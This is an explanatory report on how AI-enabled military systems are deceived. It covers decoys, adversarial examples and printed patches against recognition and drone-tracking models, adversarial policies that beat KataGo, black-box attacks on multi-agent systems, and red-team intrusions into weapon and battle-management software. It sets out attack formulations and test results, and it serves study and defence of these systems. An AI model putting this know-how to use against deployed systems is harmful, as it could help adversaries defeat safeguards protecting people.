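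In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues that AI can help conceal weapons as well as find them, so better detection does not guarantee a clearer battlefield. He is responding to strategists who expected AI to expose mobile missile launchers and submarines, which would leave nuclear forces open to a surprise attack. A planner who can model the enemy's sensors and analysis can use software to search for the arrangement of dummies, movements and false signals that the enemy is most likely to misread.

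The contest between finder and hider depends mainly on which side learns faster. The finder can retrain its software when it discovers a deception, but Layton warns that there may not be enough new data or time to do so during a battle. The hider has to guess how well each deception is working, because an enemy that has seen through a dummy may just ignore it. Neither Layton nor Geist could measure which side learns faster.

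### Limits on what decoys can do

Seekers have become much better at rejecting the older decoys. A flare burning at 2,000 kelvin radiates most strongly at a wavelength of about 1.4 micrometres, and hot metal at 900 kelvin at about 3.2, so a seeker that compares two wavelengths can tell them apart. Other seekers form an image of the whole aircraft, or detect that a flare slows down as soon as it leaves the aircraft. Flare makers have responded with flares that copy an engine's radiation more closely or keep up with the aircraft for longer. A flare's success against a seeker from the 1970s is therefore poor evidence that it would work against a current one.

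Dummies also cost money, and someone has to build, place and move them. Suppose a defender has 10 launchers and adds 20 dummies that the attacker cannot tell apart from them. If the attacker fires 10 missiles at different targets and every missile hits, it destroys an average of 3.3 real launchers instead of 10. If the attacker can identify half of the dummies, the average rises to 5. The dummies still help, but whether they are worth buying depends on their cost compared with that of the launchers they save.

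Decoys fool people too, which is the harder objection for supporters of human-machine teams to answer. In 1986 Libya used what Schulte calls "phantom targets" to trick American forces into wasting missiles. Three of the six Harpoons that US forces fired missed, and Schulte reports that the phantom targets were believed to be the cause.

During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, Yugoslav forces set out dummy tanks, guns and bridges. NATO aircrews chose targets largely from above 15,000 feet. US officials first claimed that NATO had destroyed about 120 tanks, and a later NATO review reduced this to 93. An unpublished US Air Force survey that leaked in 2000 reportedly counted only 14 wrecks. The gap shows that having people choose the targets and assess the results did not produce a reliable count. It does not measure how many dummies the crews bombed, because Yugoslav forces could tow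 wrecks away and pilots can overestimate damage even without decoys.

Ukraine also used wooden copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher as decoys in 2022, and its officials said in August that they had drawn at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles. Russian drones photographed the copies, and people used the pictures to order the strikes. Ukraine had a reason to advertise its success, so the number may be too high. If the account is right, the decoys deceived the people ordering the strikes before anyone launched a missile. Experiments on human judgement can investigate why operators accept false targets, because they can control what each person sees.

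### From old seekers to learned recognition

Schulte's percentages should not be applied to current weapons. The Center for Maritime Strategy, a US think tank, points out that they describe systems from the 1950s to the 1970s in wars between unequal opponents. Wills (2022), a naval historian there, adds the few later cases. Missiles hit an unarmed ship, *Swift*, in 2016 and two warships that did not use their defences, Israel's *Hanit* in 2006 and Russia's *Moskva* in 2022. The American destroyers *Mason* and *Nitze* defeated an attack in 2016. These cases fit the earlier pattern that prepared ships do better, but Wills considers them too few and too unclear to show how new technology has changed the odds.

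Deceiving a learned recognition system also differs from deceiving a radar. Tzemah could reason from physics about how a radar had to behave, and his guesses held up against a missile he had never seen. A learned system relies on thousands of features its makers may not be able to list. It may ignore a crude dummy that would have fooled a simpler seeker, yet fail on something that looks harmless to a person, including patterns an opponent has computed to fool it. The old record contains no failure rate for that kind of attack.

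The risk that many copies fail together does carry over to autonomous weapons. The 47 Styx missiles did not fail independently, and neither would 47 drones with the same recognition model. Retraining can fix all the drones at once, but only after someone has noticed the failure and collected examples. The operators in a human-machine team might be more varied, though they would lose much of that advantage if they all watched the same video feed.

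To update the naval figures, Wills proposes that the US Navy fit a retiring cruiser with current automated defences, take the crew off and fire salvos of real missiles at it. Testing drones against dummies would be far cheaper. The people laying out the range could mix real vehicles with dummies and disguised vehicles, and change the dummies after each round. The same drones could attack with and without an operator who can reject each target.

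## Inputs and manoeuvres that mislead learned models

A decoy such as a wooden rocket launcher works by resembling the real thing, but an attacker can sometimes fool a learned model without any resemblance. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a learned model misreads it, and the alteration may look meaningless to a person. In a well-known demonstration from 2018, researchers printed a plastic turtle with a surface pattern that made image-recognition software label it a rifle. Similarly, an opponent facing software that chooses moves or manoeuvres can find a way of playing that leads it into mistakes. Both kinds of attack work very well in laboratories, but it is much less clear how often they would work on a moving weapon whose makers keep its software secret.

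### How small changes produce a large error

To a recognition model, a picture is a long list of numbers, which the model turns into a score for each possible label. During training, software adjusts the model to reduce its error on labelled pictures. An attacker leaves the model as it is and adjusts the picture to increase the error. The attacker looks for the change δ that

maximises L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

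Here x is the original picture, y is its correct label, δ is the change the attacker makes and f is the model, so f(x + δ) is the model's output for the altered picture. The loss L measures how wrong that output is. The attacker keeps the size of the change, ‖δ‖, to at most ε, which is usually small enough for a person to overlook.

Tiny changes to an input can have a large effect on a model's output because they add up. Suppose a model calculates a score for "tank" as a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture, where each weight is 0.1 or −0.1. Shifting every number by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score reduces it by 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 3.1. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.06. Real models are more complicated than a weighted sum, but for small changes they behave enough like one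 for the attack to work.

This method requires the attacker to edit the numbers directly, which on a battlefield would mean breaking into the drone or the network behind it. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, point out that an intruder who got that far could do more destructive things. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly notes that ordinary cyber attacks are often more practical than mathematical ones for someone with access to the system.

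Without that access, the attacker has to change the scene in front of the camera, for example by putting a printed pattern, or patch, on a vehicle. The pattern has to work however the camera happens to see it, so the attacker looks for the pattern p that

maximises the average of L(f(t(x, p)), y) over many views t.

Each t is one way the scene x and the pattern p might reach the camera, with its own angle, distance, light and blur. A pattern that works perfectly from one angle can score worse on this average than one that works moderately well from every angle. Distance is especially difficult because a pattern that is 100 pixels wide at 20 metres is only 10 pixels wide at 200 metres, and most of its detail is lost.

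A second type of sensor makes the attack harder still, because a printed pattern has no effect on radar. If the attacker has a separate trick for each sensor, the benefit of combining them depends on how often the tricks work. Suppose three sensors decide by majority vote and the attacker has an independent 20 per cent chance of fooling each. The attacker will fool at least two of them about 10 per cent of the time. If the chance is 60 per cent for each, the attacker will fool at least two about 65 per cent of the time, which is slightly worse than relying on one sensor.

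Sensors can also fail together without an attacker. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. According to Zhang and colleagues, two of the car's three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly. The software changed its classification of her at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded its record of her movement each time, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Zhang and colleagues recommend software that keeps an object's history even when its label changes. That would help a weapon with several sensors, but many small attack drones have only a camera.

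### What the attacker has to know

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, the numbers set by training, and can calculate which changes will increase the error. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model. One common approach is to train a substitute, design a pattern that fools it, and hope that the pattern transfers, meaning that it also fools the real model. An attacker may also have partial knowledge, such as the training pictures or the model's general design.

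Zhang and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps, using a simple model and a public collection of small pictures in ten categories. The model labelled 73 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly.

| What the attacker has | Model's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Parameters, training data and design | 8% |
| Training data and design | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Design only | 15% |
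| None of these | 18% |

Random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time, so even the attacker who knew nothing about the model reduced its accuracy to only a little above chance. When the researchers blurred that attacker's training pictures to imitate an enemy with a different camera, the model's accuracy rose only to 20 per cent. Keeping the model secret was therefore a weak defence in this experiment. However, the attackers could alter every pixel, which an enemy with a printed pattern cannot do, and the researchers warn that the numbers will vary between models.

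They also tried two defences. One was to split the training data among three models and keep two in reserve in case an enemy stole the first. Each model learned from less data, and its accuracy under a black-box attack was 10 to 12 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a single model trained on all the data. The other was to shuffle the pixels in a way the attacker could not easily copy. This made attacks much less effective but also reduced the model's ordinary accuracy by 20 per cent.

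### A Jeep in the desert

The RAND team drove a Jeep around a remote property with desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They fixed printed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. The team then ran three detection models on the video to see whether they would find the vehicle. It had designed the patches with full knowledge of these models, which gave the attack its best chance.

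Adding the patches to the pictures digitally reduced detection to nearly zero for all three models. The printed patches were much less effective. From low heights they could disrupt detection, for example by making a model mark the Jeep as two objects, but above about 100 feet (30 metres) the camera could no longer resolve the patterns and the effect disappeared. The models were also imperfect without any patches, since two had not been designed for desert conditions and one often labelled the Jeep a building.

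Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US military systems than academic papers imply. They estimated that hiding something from surveillance aircraft at 25,000 feet would take patches at least the size of football fields. A one-metre patch that works only within 30 metres of a camera would have to be about 250 metres wide to work against the same camera at that height. A patch that large could cover only something that stays in one place. A powerful zoom lens would reduce the size needed, because it would show the patch in more detail as well as the vehicle.

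They also calculated that a patch that worked 99 per cent of the time would still let the software identify a moving vehicle once in every 100 pictures, or every 3.3 seconds at 30 pictures a second. This treats each picture as a separate trial, but consecutive pictures from a video are nearly identical, so the software might miss the vehicle for a minute and then find it in several pictures in a row. An identification every few seconds is enough for an aircraft tracking a truck from far away, but it may not be enough for a drone that must keep its lock during a nine-second final approach.

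The 2022 study covered only attempts to hide things, not patterns that create false targets. It also assumed that people would review each detection, so its reassuring conclusion is partly about a human-machine team. DARPA has since begun a programme, SABER, to try attacks of this kind on battlefield systems.

### Cheaper tricks

The RAND researchers found that simple methods often worked better than mathematical ones. In one test, software that identifies speakers named the right person in 82 per cent of unaltered Mandarin recordings. A sophisticated attack that added specially computed noise reduced this to 70 per cent, while plain static reduced it to 56 per cent and lowering the sampling rate, which discards some of the information, reduced it to 32 per cent. Listeners could not hear the difference when the researchers lowered the rate by a tenth. The sophisticated attack was designed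 to defeat transcription software, so this was not quite a fair test of it, but an attacker who only wants the system to fail may not need it.

The best-known example of a simple trick comes from DARPA's Squad X project, which developed sensors to warn infantry of approaching people. Paul Scharre tells the story in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* repeats it. Marines spent six days walking in front of the system so that engineers could collect training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the sensor without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more hid under a cardboard box, and Phil Root of DARPA recalled hearing them giggle. Another held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

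The Marines knew that the system had learned to recognise people walking, so they avoided looking like people walking. They did not know the model's parameters or compute anything. Scharre calls the problem distributional shift, meaning that a system receives inputs unlike those it was trained on.

This was a game, not a controlled trial. The published accounts give no false-alarm rate, do not say how the sensor performed against Marines who simply walked up to it, and include no human sentry for comparison. They also differ slightly on the somersaults. WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023) says they covered 300 yards. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not show what AI could do in 2023, and detectors have improved since. The test is still good evidence that people who have watched a system for a week can invent disguises its engineers did not foresee. Root could hear the Marines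 under the box, so a guard within earshot would have caught at least two of them.

### An umbrella that draws a drone closer

A pattern is more likely to mislead the model when the camera is close. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked drones that automatically follow a person at distances of up to about 20 metres. Police forces and film-makers use such drones. The drone's tracking software stores a picture of the target, searches for the same object in each new picture and draws a box around it. If the box shrinks, the drone flies forward until the box returns to its original size.

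An attacker can exploit this by making the software draw the box around only part of the target. An object's apparent width is inversely proportional to its distance, so if the box covers half the person's width, the drone must halve its distance to restore the box to its original size. The researchers printed patterns on umbrellas to produce this effect. Once the drone is close enough, somebody can catch it with a net gun or knock it down.

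The first physical tests were white-box attacks on four tracking models, each from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone forward instead of flying it, and stopped when the box had returned to its original size. Every trial ended within the 9-metre range of a net gun, but some had begun inside that range. A harder test was bringing the drone within half a metre, close enough to hit. Umbrellas with the researchers' most advanced pattern did this in every trial against the two models they tried it on, and simpler patterns never did. With only seven trials per model, a pattern that worked 65 per cent of the time would still succeed in all seven about one time in 20.

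The team then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without access to their software. A DJI Mini 4 Pro that began 12 metres away came within 9 metres in six flights and within 6 metres in three, but never crashed. A DJI Neo crashed in six flights and a HoverAir in eight. Both are very light and follow their target from only about 2 metres, so the umbrella had to draw them a much shorter distance.

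These flights are the strongest evidence here that an attack can work outdoors on a product whose software the attacker has not seen. They also show how much less effective an attack is when the attacker has not seen the software. Only one of the printed patterns worked on the commercial drones, and it was simpler than the one that had pulled the hand-carried drone into reach. In software tests, the advanced patterns averaged only 4 per cent on models other than the one they were designed for, while the simpler patterns averaged 13 per cent. RAND's small-picture experiment, in which an attacker with no knowledge did nearly as well as one with full knowledge, is therefore a poor guide to attacks on tracking software.

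The pattern that worked also looked rather like a standing person. In the software tests, an umbrella with an ordinary photograph of the target scored 36 per cent, slightly better than the simpler patterns' 34 per cent, although it did much worse with unfamiliar people and places. The table of flight results includes no umbrella with a photograph, so it is hard to tell how much of the pattern's success came from calculation and how much from looking like a small picture of a person, as a conventional decoy would.

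Defences that check whether a tracked object behaves consistently performed poorly. One detected 61 per cent of the attacks at first, but only 3 per cent after the researchers redesigned their patterns to evade it. Another still detected 52 per cent of the redesigned attacks, but it also raised an alarm for 66 per cent of ordinary umbrellas, so an operator would soon learn to ignore its alarms.

FlyTrap's main effect would be useless against most attack drones, since they are meant to reach the target anyway. But Ukrainian and Russian terminal guidance also keeps a lock on an object a pilot has selected, and a pattern that moved the lock could spoil the drone's aim. Nobody has published a test of this. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses the last 20 metres in about 0.7 seconds, so a pattern that works only within that distance would have little time to divert it. Xie and colleagues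 found that some patterns might work at 30 or 40 metres with a high-resolution camera.

An operator would have little time to react. In one flight, the DJI Mini 4 Pro was moving forward at 5 metres a second and descending at 2.5, a combined speed of 5.6 metres a second. At that speed, it would cover 12 metres in about two seconds. The tracking box on the controller's screen jumped to a small part of the umbrella, so the operator could have seen the error, but would have had to understand it and take over almost at once.

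### Ways of playing that defeat a stronger program

An attacker can mislead a learned system without touching its sensors or its software. An adversarial policy is a way of playing or manoeuvring that someone has found by searching for a particular opponent's mistakes. The attacker keeps the opponent's policy v fixed and looks for the policy a that

maximises the expected value of R(a, v),

where R is the attacker's result, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Ordinary self-play looks for a policy that does well against copies of itself. An adversarial policy has to beat only v, and may be terrible against everyone else.

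*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Gleave and colleagues with introducing adversarial policies. In 2020 they trained players for simulated contests between human-like robots, including one in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker learned to lie on the ground in an odd position without obstructing the runner, and the runner usually fell over. The runner did much better when the researchers hid the blocker's position from it, which showed that the blocker was winning because of what the runner observed.

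The best evidence that this also happens to very strong systems comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained an attacker against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger to groups of this shape and often reacts too late to save them.

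The attacker could beat KataGo even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and won convincingly against several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Although he needed a computer to find the weakness, anyone who reads the paper can try to exploit it.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that researchers then retrained an earlier attacker, which won 65 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. In February 2024 the developer added positions from the new attacks. The researchers adapted their attacker again, and it won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions a move. Newly trained attackers also beat the researchers'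 own copies of KataGo, which had been through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a program with a different type of neural network.

The retraining did help, since the later attackers won less often than the original had against an unprepared KataGo. The researchers thought it might be narrowing the range of attacks that work. KataGo has continued to develop since May 2024, so the 56 per cent win rate may not apply to the current version. But winning 56 per cent of games against a program no human can match in normal play still shows a serious weakness.

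According to the paper, people can easily find the right moves in the positions that defeat KataGo. This is probably the clearest case in which a person could rescue a much stronger machine. The supervisor would have to recognise the ring in time and overrule a program that is nearly always right, and overruling such a program in chess usually does harm. A supervisor who knew about the attack could defer to the program except when the ring appeared, but without that knowledge would have no reason to distrust the program's move there.

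### Whether this applies to air combat

Programs that fly fighter aircraft learn in much the same way as KataGo. The strongest practice opponent in DARPA's AlphaDogfight tournament trained against earlier copies of itself, so it too could have weaknesses that those copies never exploited. Weapons in the field also run the same software between updates, which gives an attacker an unchanging opponent to search for weaknesses.

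Unlike a fighter pilot, however, KataGo's attackers could download the program, play it as often as they liked and lose without consequence. The human pilot in AlphaDogfight had only five fights to find a weakness. An air force could search thoroughly for weaknesses only if it captured the enemy's software or built a good imitation of it. A pilot is also more constrained than a Go player, who can place a stone on almost any empty point. Some manoeuvres that would confuse the software may be impossible to fly or give the enemy an easy shot.

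Recent research suggests that attackers could use an imitation of a model to work out how to mislead the original. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, attacked teams of cooperating software agents without seeing their internal workings. Their method records what the agents observe and do, and trains substitutes to copy them. At each moment it picks the agent whose mistake would most harm the team, then uses the substitute to calculate a false observation that should cause that mistake. In eight simulated environments it outperformed four existing methods in almost every case, and its changes to the observations were smaller and harder to detect.

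The method still requires a great deal of access. The attacker must control an agent's actions during training and alter what an agent observes during the attack, and the victims' policies must stay fixed. An enemy who had captured several drones could perhaps meet the first condition in a laboratory, but would then have to feed precisely calculated false observations to a drone in flight.

*Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) suggests that an attacker could infer a drone's navigation policy from the unencrypted position and velocity reports that drones and other aircraft broadcast for traffic control. A military drone is unlikely to broadcast its position, but radar could give an attacker some of the same information.

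Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, assume less access. Their attacker can see what the victim observes but can influence the victim only through its own moves. A language model writes several scoring rules for training the attacker, another model picks the one that worked best, and the cycle repeats. In simulated sumo wrestling, for example, a rule might reward the attacker for making its opponent unstable as well as for winning. Jiang and colleagues report more successful attacks than earlier methods achieved. Automating the design of scoring rules would reduce the expert work an attacker needs, and language models have become much more capable since 2025. But the attacker still has to train against a fixed opponent.

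A team of drones may also fail for reasons largely unrelated to deception. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* criticises earlier research in which an attacker took over one member of a team. Making one member act at random was enough to severely increase the team's failure rate. A study that doesn't compare its attack with random behaviour can't show whether the attacker misled the other members or just deprived them of a teammate.

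### Training against false positions

The most encouraging recent result for defenders concerns false satellite positions. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) simulated a drone that has to reach its destination without hitting other moving aircraft. They trained its navigation policy with increasingly strong errors in its observations, calculated to do the most damage, and then tested it with false satellite positions, which the training had not included.

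When the false signals followed a fixed pattern, the new policy completed about 99 to 100 per cent of its missions, while the best existing method for making policies robust completed only 20 to 24 per cent. A policy with no special protection did better than the existing method but much worse than the new policy. Preparing a drone for one kind of attack can evidently make it worse against another, so a manufacturer's claim that its software is "robust" means little without a list of the attacks used to test it.

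The new policy's success depends on a fairly easy simulation. The other aircraft flew fixed paths and broadcast their positions to the drone, whereas an enemy fighter would do neither. A more convincing test would let an attacker train against the finished policy, as was done with KataGo, and look for false position reports that still defeat it.

Training of this kind also can't help if an intruder changes the drone's commands after its navigation software has issued them. *ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) proposed a separate program that checks and corrects the commands. In tests, the program completed 95 per cent of missions when an attacker altered one type of command, but only 67 per cent when the attacker altered all four.

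None of these experiments involved air combat, and all the drone results come from simulations. The experiments make it plausible that an enemy could find a manoeuvre or false signal that reliably defeats an autonomous fighter, but they do not show how common such weaknesses are or how long it would take to find one.

### What "easy to fool" means

A trick that deceives a machine can be cheap to use even if it took a lot of work to develop. A cardboard box costs almost nothing, and the Marines thought of using one after only a few days of watching the system. A printed umbrella is also cheap, but designing its pattern took a research team, videos of people in several locations and tracking models to experiment on. Once someone has done that work, the result is easy to copy, so governments could find an expensive search worthwhile if the enemy has thousands of weapons with the same software.

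Xie and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get the knowledge it needs by buying a drone of the same model as the target and extracting its software. An army may also be able to extract software from enemy drones that land without exploding, although encryption would make this harder. Zhang and colleagues advise the Pentagon to protect its training data and model parameters above all.

Without a copy of the interceptor's software, an attacker has to experiment in combat. Suppose interceptors stop 60 per cent of incoming drones, and a new manoeuvre would reduce that to 40 per cent. The attacker would need to send about 97 drones that use the manoeuvre and 97 that do not to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A country that launches drones by the hundred can run that test, provided it can learn which ones got through. Testing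 20 manoeuvres would take about 2,000 drones. With a working copy of the software and a good simulator, the same tests might take an afternoon.

How long a trick keeps working depends on how well a correction generalises. In another RAND experiment, adding simulated metal reflectors to vehicles in radar images cut a standard measure of the detection model's performance from 57 to 32 per cent. Retraining on such images restored it to 56. Retraining KataGo weakened one version of the attack, but the researchers found another version of the same basic idea. A radar model facing an enemy who keeps changing the reflectors might do less well than RAND's single round of retraining suggests. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also note in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that training against attacks takes a lot of computing power, and that more sophisticated attacks can still get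 past the best current defences.

Zhang and colleagues estimated that a defender who has noticed an attack would need days to weeks to develop a countermeasure and hours to send out new software. They did not estimate how long noticing the attack would take, which they said would depend on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts. If interceptors normally miss 40 per cent of the time, a few extra misses will not stand out.

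## What red teams found in weapon subsystems and battle-management software

An enemy who breaks into a weapon's software can change what a sensor reported, what the software does with the report, or what the operator sees, all without dummy launchers or printed patterns. Red teams, testers who play the adversary, have gained this kind of access to many American weapons under development, often with simple tools. There is much less public evidence on whether they could use that access to mislead software that chooses targets.

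### How intrusion differs from deceiving a sensor

When a decoy fools a radar, the radar is working properly and measuring a real echo. An intruder, however, can falsify a record further along the processing chain, even when the scene is ordinary and the sensor is accurate. A better sensor does not help against this. Encryption, access controls and change logs may help, but they do nothing against a decoy.

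Security specialists distinguish attacks on availability, integrity and confidentiality. An attack on availability stops the system from working, much as jamming does, and the crew can usually tell that something is wrong. An attack on integrity changes data or software while the system appears to work normally, so it resembles spoofing. An attack on confidentiality steals information, such as a copy of a recognition model that an enemy can then search for weaknesses.

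The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that weapons can be vulnerable even without a direct internet connection. It found that some officials thought the lack of one made their weapons fairly safe. Radio and radar receivers also take in data from outside, and USB devices and discs can carry software into a system that has no network connection. An intruder can also enter through one part and move to another. In 2015 researchers broke into an internet-connected component of a Jeep Cherokee and from there took control of its brakes and shut off its engine.

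### One false track in a shared picture

Battle-management software merges sensor reports, tracks forces and proposes which unit should act on which target. Its basic record is the track, an estimate of an object's position, speed and identity that the software updates as new reports arrive.

If an intruder gets one false report into an air defence network, the software compares it with the tracks it already holds. If the reported position is close to an existing track, the software may merge the two and shift that track away from the real aircraft. Otherwise it opens a new track. Other radars may detect nothing there, but that does not prove the track false, because hills often hide a low-flying drone from all but one radar.

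The software then classifies the track as hostile based on its speed and direction, and the network copies it to every unit. Another program proposes which launcher should fire. If the rules call for two interceptors per hostile track, five false tracks use up ten interceptors. Nobody finds any wreckage afterwards, so the software may record a miss and propose another shot.

The intruder could also delete a real track or relabel an enemy aircraft as friendly. Human approval of each shot lets an operator reject false targets, but it gives little protection against these changes because the operator never sees a target that the intruder has removed from the list.

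Sharing target data also makes launchers more likely to fail together. If ten launchers each have their own radar, and a decoy has an independent 20 per cent chance of fooling each one, the decoy fools two on average and has about a one in ten million chance of fooling all ten. If all ten instead take their targets from one database, and an intruder has a 20 per cent chance of getting a false track into it, the average is still two, but all ten are misled together one time in five. In compensation, a shared picture lets the software compare radars and flag a report that only one of them supports.

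The weapon may provide a last check. An interceptor with a camera, like the one near Kharkiv, would reach empty sky, and the defender would lose time and perhaps an interceptor. A missile aimed at ground coordinates may have no such check, so a false position could make it hit whatever is there.

### The American tests of 2012 to 2017

The public accounts of DASH, the Air Force's planning trials, mention no attempt to falsify data, so the best evidence on intrusion comes from tests of the weapons themselves. GAO reviewed reports of tests carried out between 2012 and 2017 and found that nearly all the major programmes that underwent operational testing had weaknesses that could have compromised a mission.

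In one case, two testers gained access to a weapon system in an hour and full control in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A test official told GAO that such times are not a useful measure of security, because a determined enemy could spend months or years on an attack. The quick guess shows that the password was weak, but we can learn little from it about how hard the rest of the system was to attack.

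One team took control of the operators' terminals. It could see their screens in real time, manipulate the system and watch how the operators responded. Another team displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. An attacker who can do that might also be able to display a false track, though GAO does not describe anyone trying. Several teams could copy, change or delete data.

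Programmes did not always fix the weaknesses that testers found. In one system, the programme had corrected only one of 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same ones to take control again. Officials said they had found a solution but had not put it in place, and attributed this to contractor error.

Security fixes are also slow for good reasons. Officials on one programme said they were supposed to install security updates within 21 days, but fully testing one could take months because a mistake in an aircraft or missile could be catastrophic. Some weapons must return to particular locations to receive updates. RAND's estimate that a defender could send out new software within hours therefore looks optimistic for weapons like these.

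The operators were poor at detecting the intruders. One team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing, and another went undetected even though it was deliberately "noisy". When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators did not suspect one because unexplained crashes were normal. In another test the intrusion alarm worked correctly, but it was always red, so users had learned to ignore it. Several systems recorded the testers' activity in logs that the operators did not review.

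Noticing the attack did not always help either. Operators in one test tried to block the intruders, who easily got around their defenses. In another test, the crew needed outside help to restore the system.

### How far the old tests can be trusted

GAO chose striking examples and withheld the names of the weapons for security reasons. It did not say how many teams got in within an hour or how many failed. One system kept out remote attackers satisfactorily but not insiders or people with physical access, such as a visitor touring a ship. An enemy in war will find it much harder to get that kind of access than a friendly tester does.

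The weapons were still in development, so their makers could have fixed the faults before delivery. Some programme officials also objected that testers had received more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that this made up for the testers' lack of time and money. Their reply is persuasive if the enemy is a large state that can spend years collecting the same information, but less so if it is a small armed group.

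Other limits on the tests probably made the weapons look safer than they were. Most tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. Testers mostly used basic to moderate techniques and looked for the easiest way in, not for every weakness. They generally left out the industrial controllers that run equipment such as a ship's engines. In some cases they could not attack a contractor's network or had to simulate the weapon's connections to other systems, the route a false track would take.

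The tests are strong evidence that serious weaknesses were common in that generation of weapons. They do not show how likely an enemy would be to break into a particular weapon during a battle, and most of the systems date from before the Pentagon made cyber security a priority in about 2014.

### The position in fiscal 2025

More recently, the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), assessed 12 systems for survivability in fiscal year 2025. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rated 6 as survivable, 2 as partly survivable and 4 as not survivable, and attributed the shortfalls mainly to weaknesses under cyber attack. Over the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems (30 per cent) were survivable.

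The rise from 30 to 50 per cent may not reflect a real improvement. If the true rate were still 30 per cent, six or more successes out of 12 would occur by chance about one time in eight. The office also assesses different weapons each year, and survivability covers physical attack as well as intrusion. The figures are stronger evidence that the problem persists than that it is shrinking.

DOT&E considered testing adequate for 16 of 26 systems, partly adequate for 6 and inadequate for 4. The limitations it found included networks and subsystems that were off-limits to cyber testers. The office also wants more red-team staff, with expertise in cloud systems, systems that exchange mission data by radio, and the use of AI for attack and defence.

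An enemy could use radio to get into a system without physical access. DOT&E reported that in fiscal 2023 relatively simple cyber attacks by radio caused critical disruptions to missions. This weakens the objection that red teams succeed mainly because they have physical access to the equipment.

DOT&E also wants the Pentagon to include cyber attacks in the simulations it uses to judge long chains of sensors and weapons. Leaving them out favours whichever side acts faster, much as SESU's assumption of correct recognition did. Live tests have gaps too, and DOT&E said it had too little data to judge whether the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, which US Cyber Command uses for its operations, would withstand a cyber attack.

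### NGC2, the Army's new command software

The US Army is building Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a platform to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril won a $100 million contract for a prototype, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies as partners. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* quotes Chiulli's warning that an adversary would probably gain "persistent undetectable access".

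Any authorised NGC2 user could open every application and all data, regardless of clearance or need, and the system kept no log of what users did. Investigators who found a false track might therefore have been unable to learn who had inserted it or what else that person had changed. In GAO's older cases, the systems kept logs but operators had failed to read them.

The platform also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious weaknesses in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment. Such counts overstate how many weaknesses an attacker could use, because scanning tools also flag faults that an attacker cannot reach, but an attacker may need only one. If each of 40 applications had an independent 2 per cent chance of giving an intruder a way in, the chance that at least one did would be 55 per cent.

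Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns during normal development. A Palantir spokesperson said nobody had found weaknesses in Palantir's own platform, which is compatible with the memo's criticism of other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the assessment had helped the Army rank and reduce the risks.

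These replies are plausible for an early prototype, and the memo records an assessment of the design, not a successful break-in. But soldiers were already using the software to fire live artillery. Anduril reported that crews at Fort Carson in Colorado fired 26 missions, and that the new software took seconds while crews with the old equipment struggled with delays. According to these accounts, the Army had sped up the process of sending targets to guns before it could control who had access to the data.

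By 2026 the platform had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Army officials said they now scan each application's code and assess its risks before it enters the system, and keep scanning it afterwards. Soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 that year in a week of simulated combat at Fort Irwin, California.

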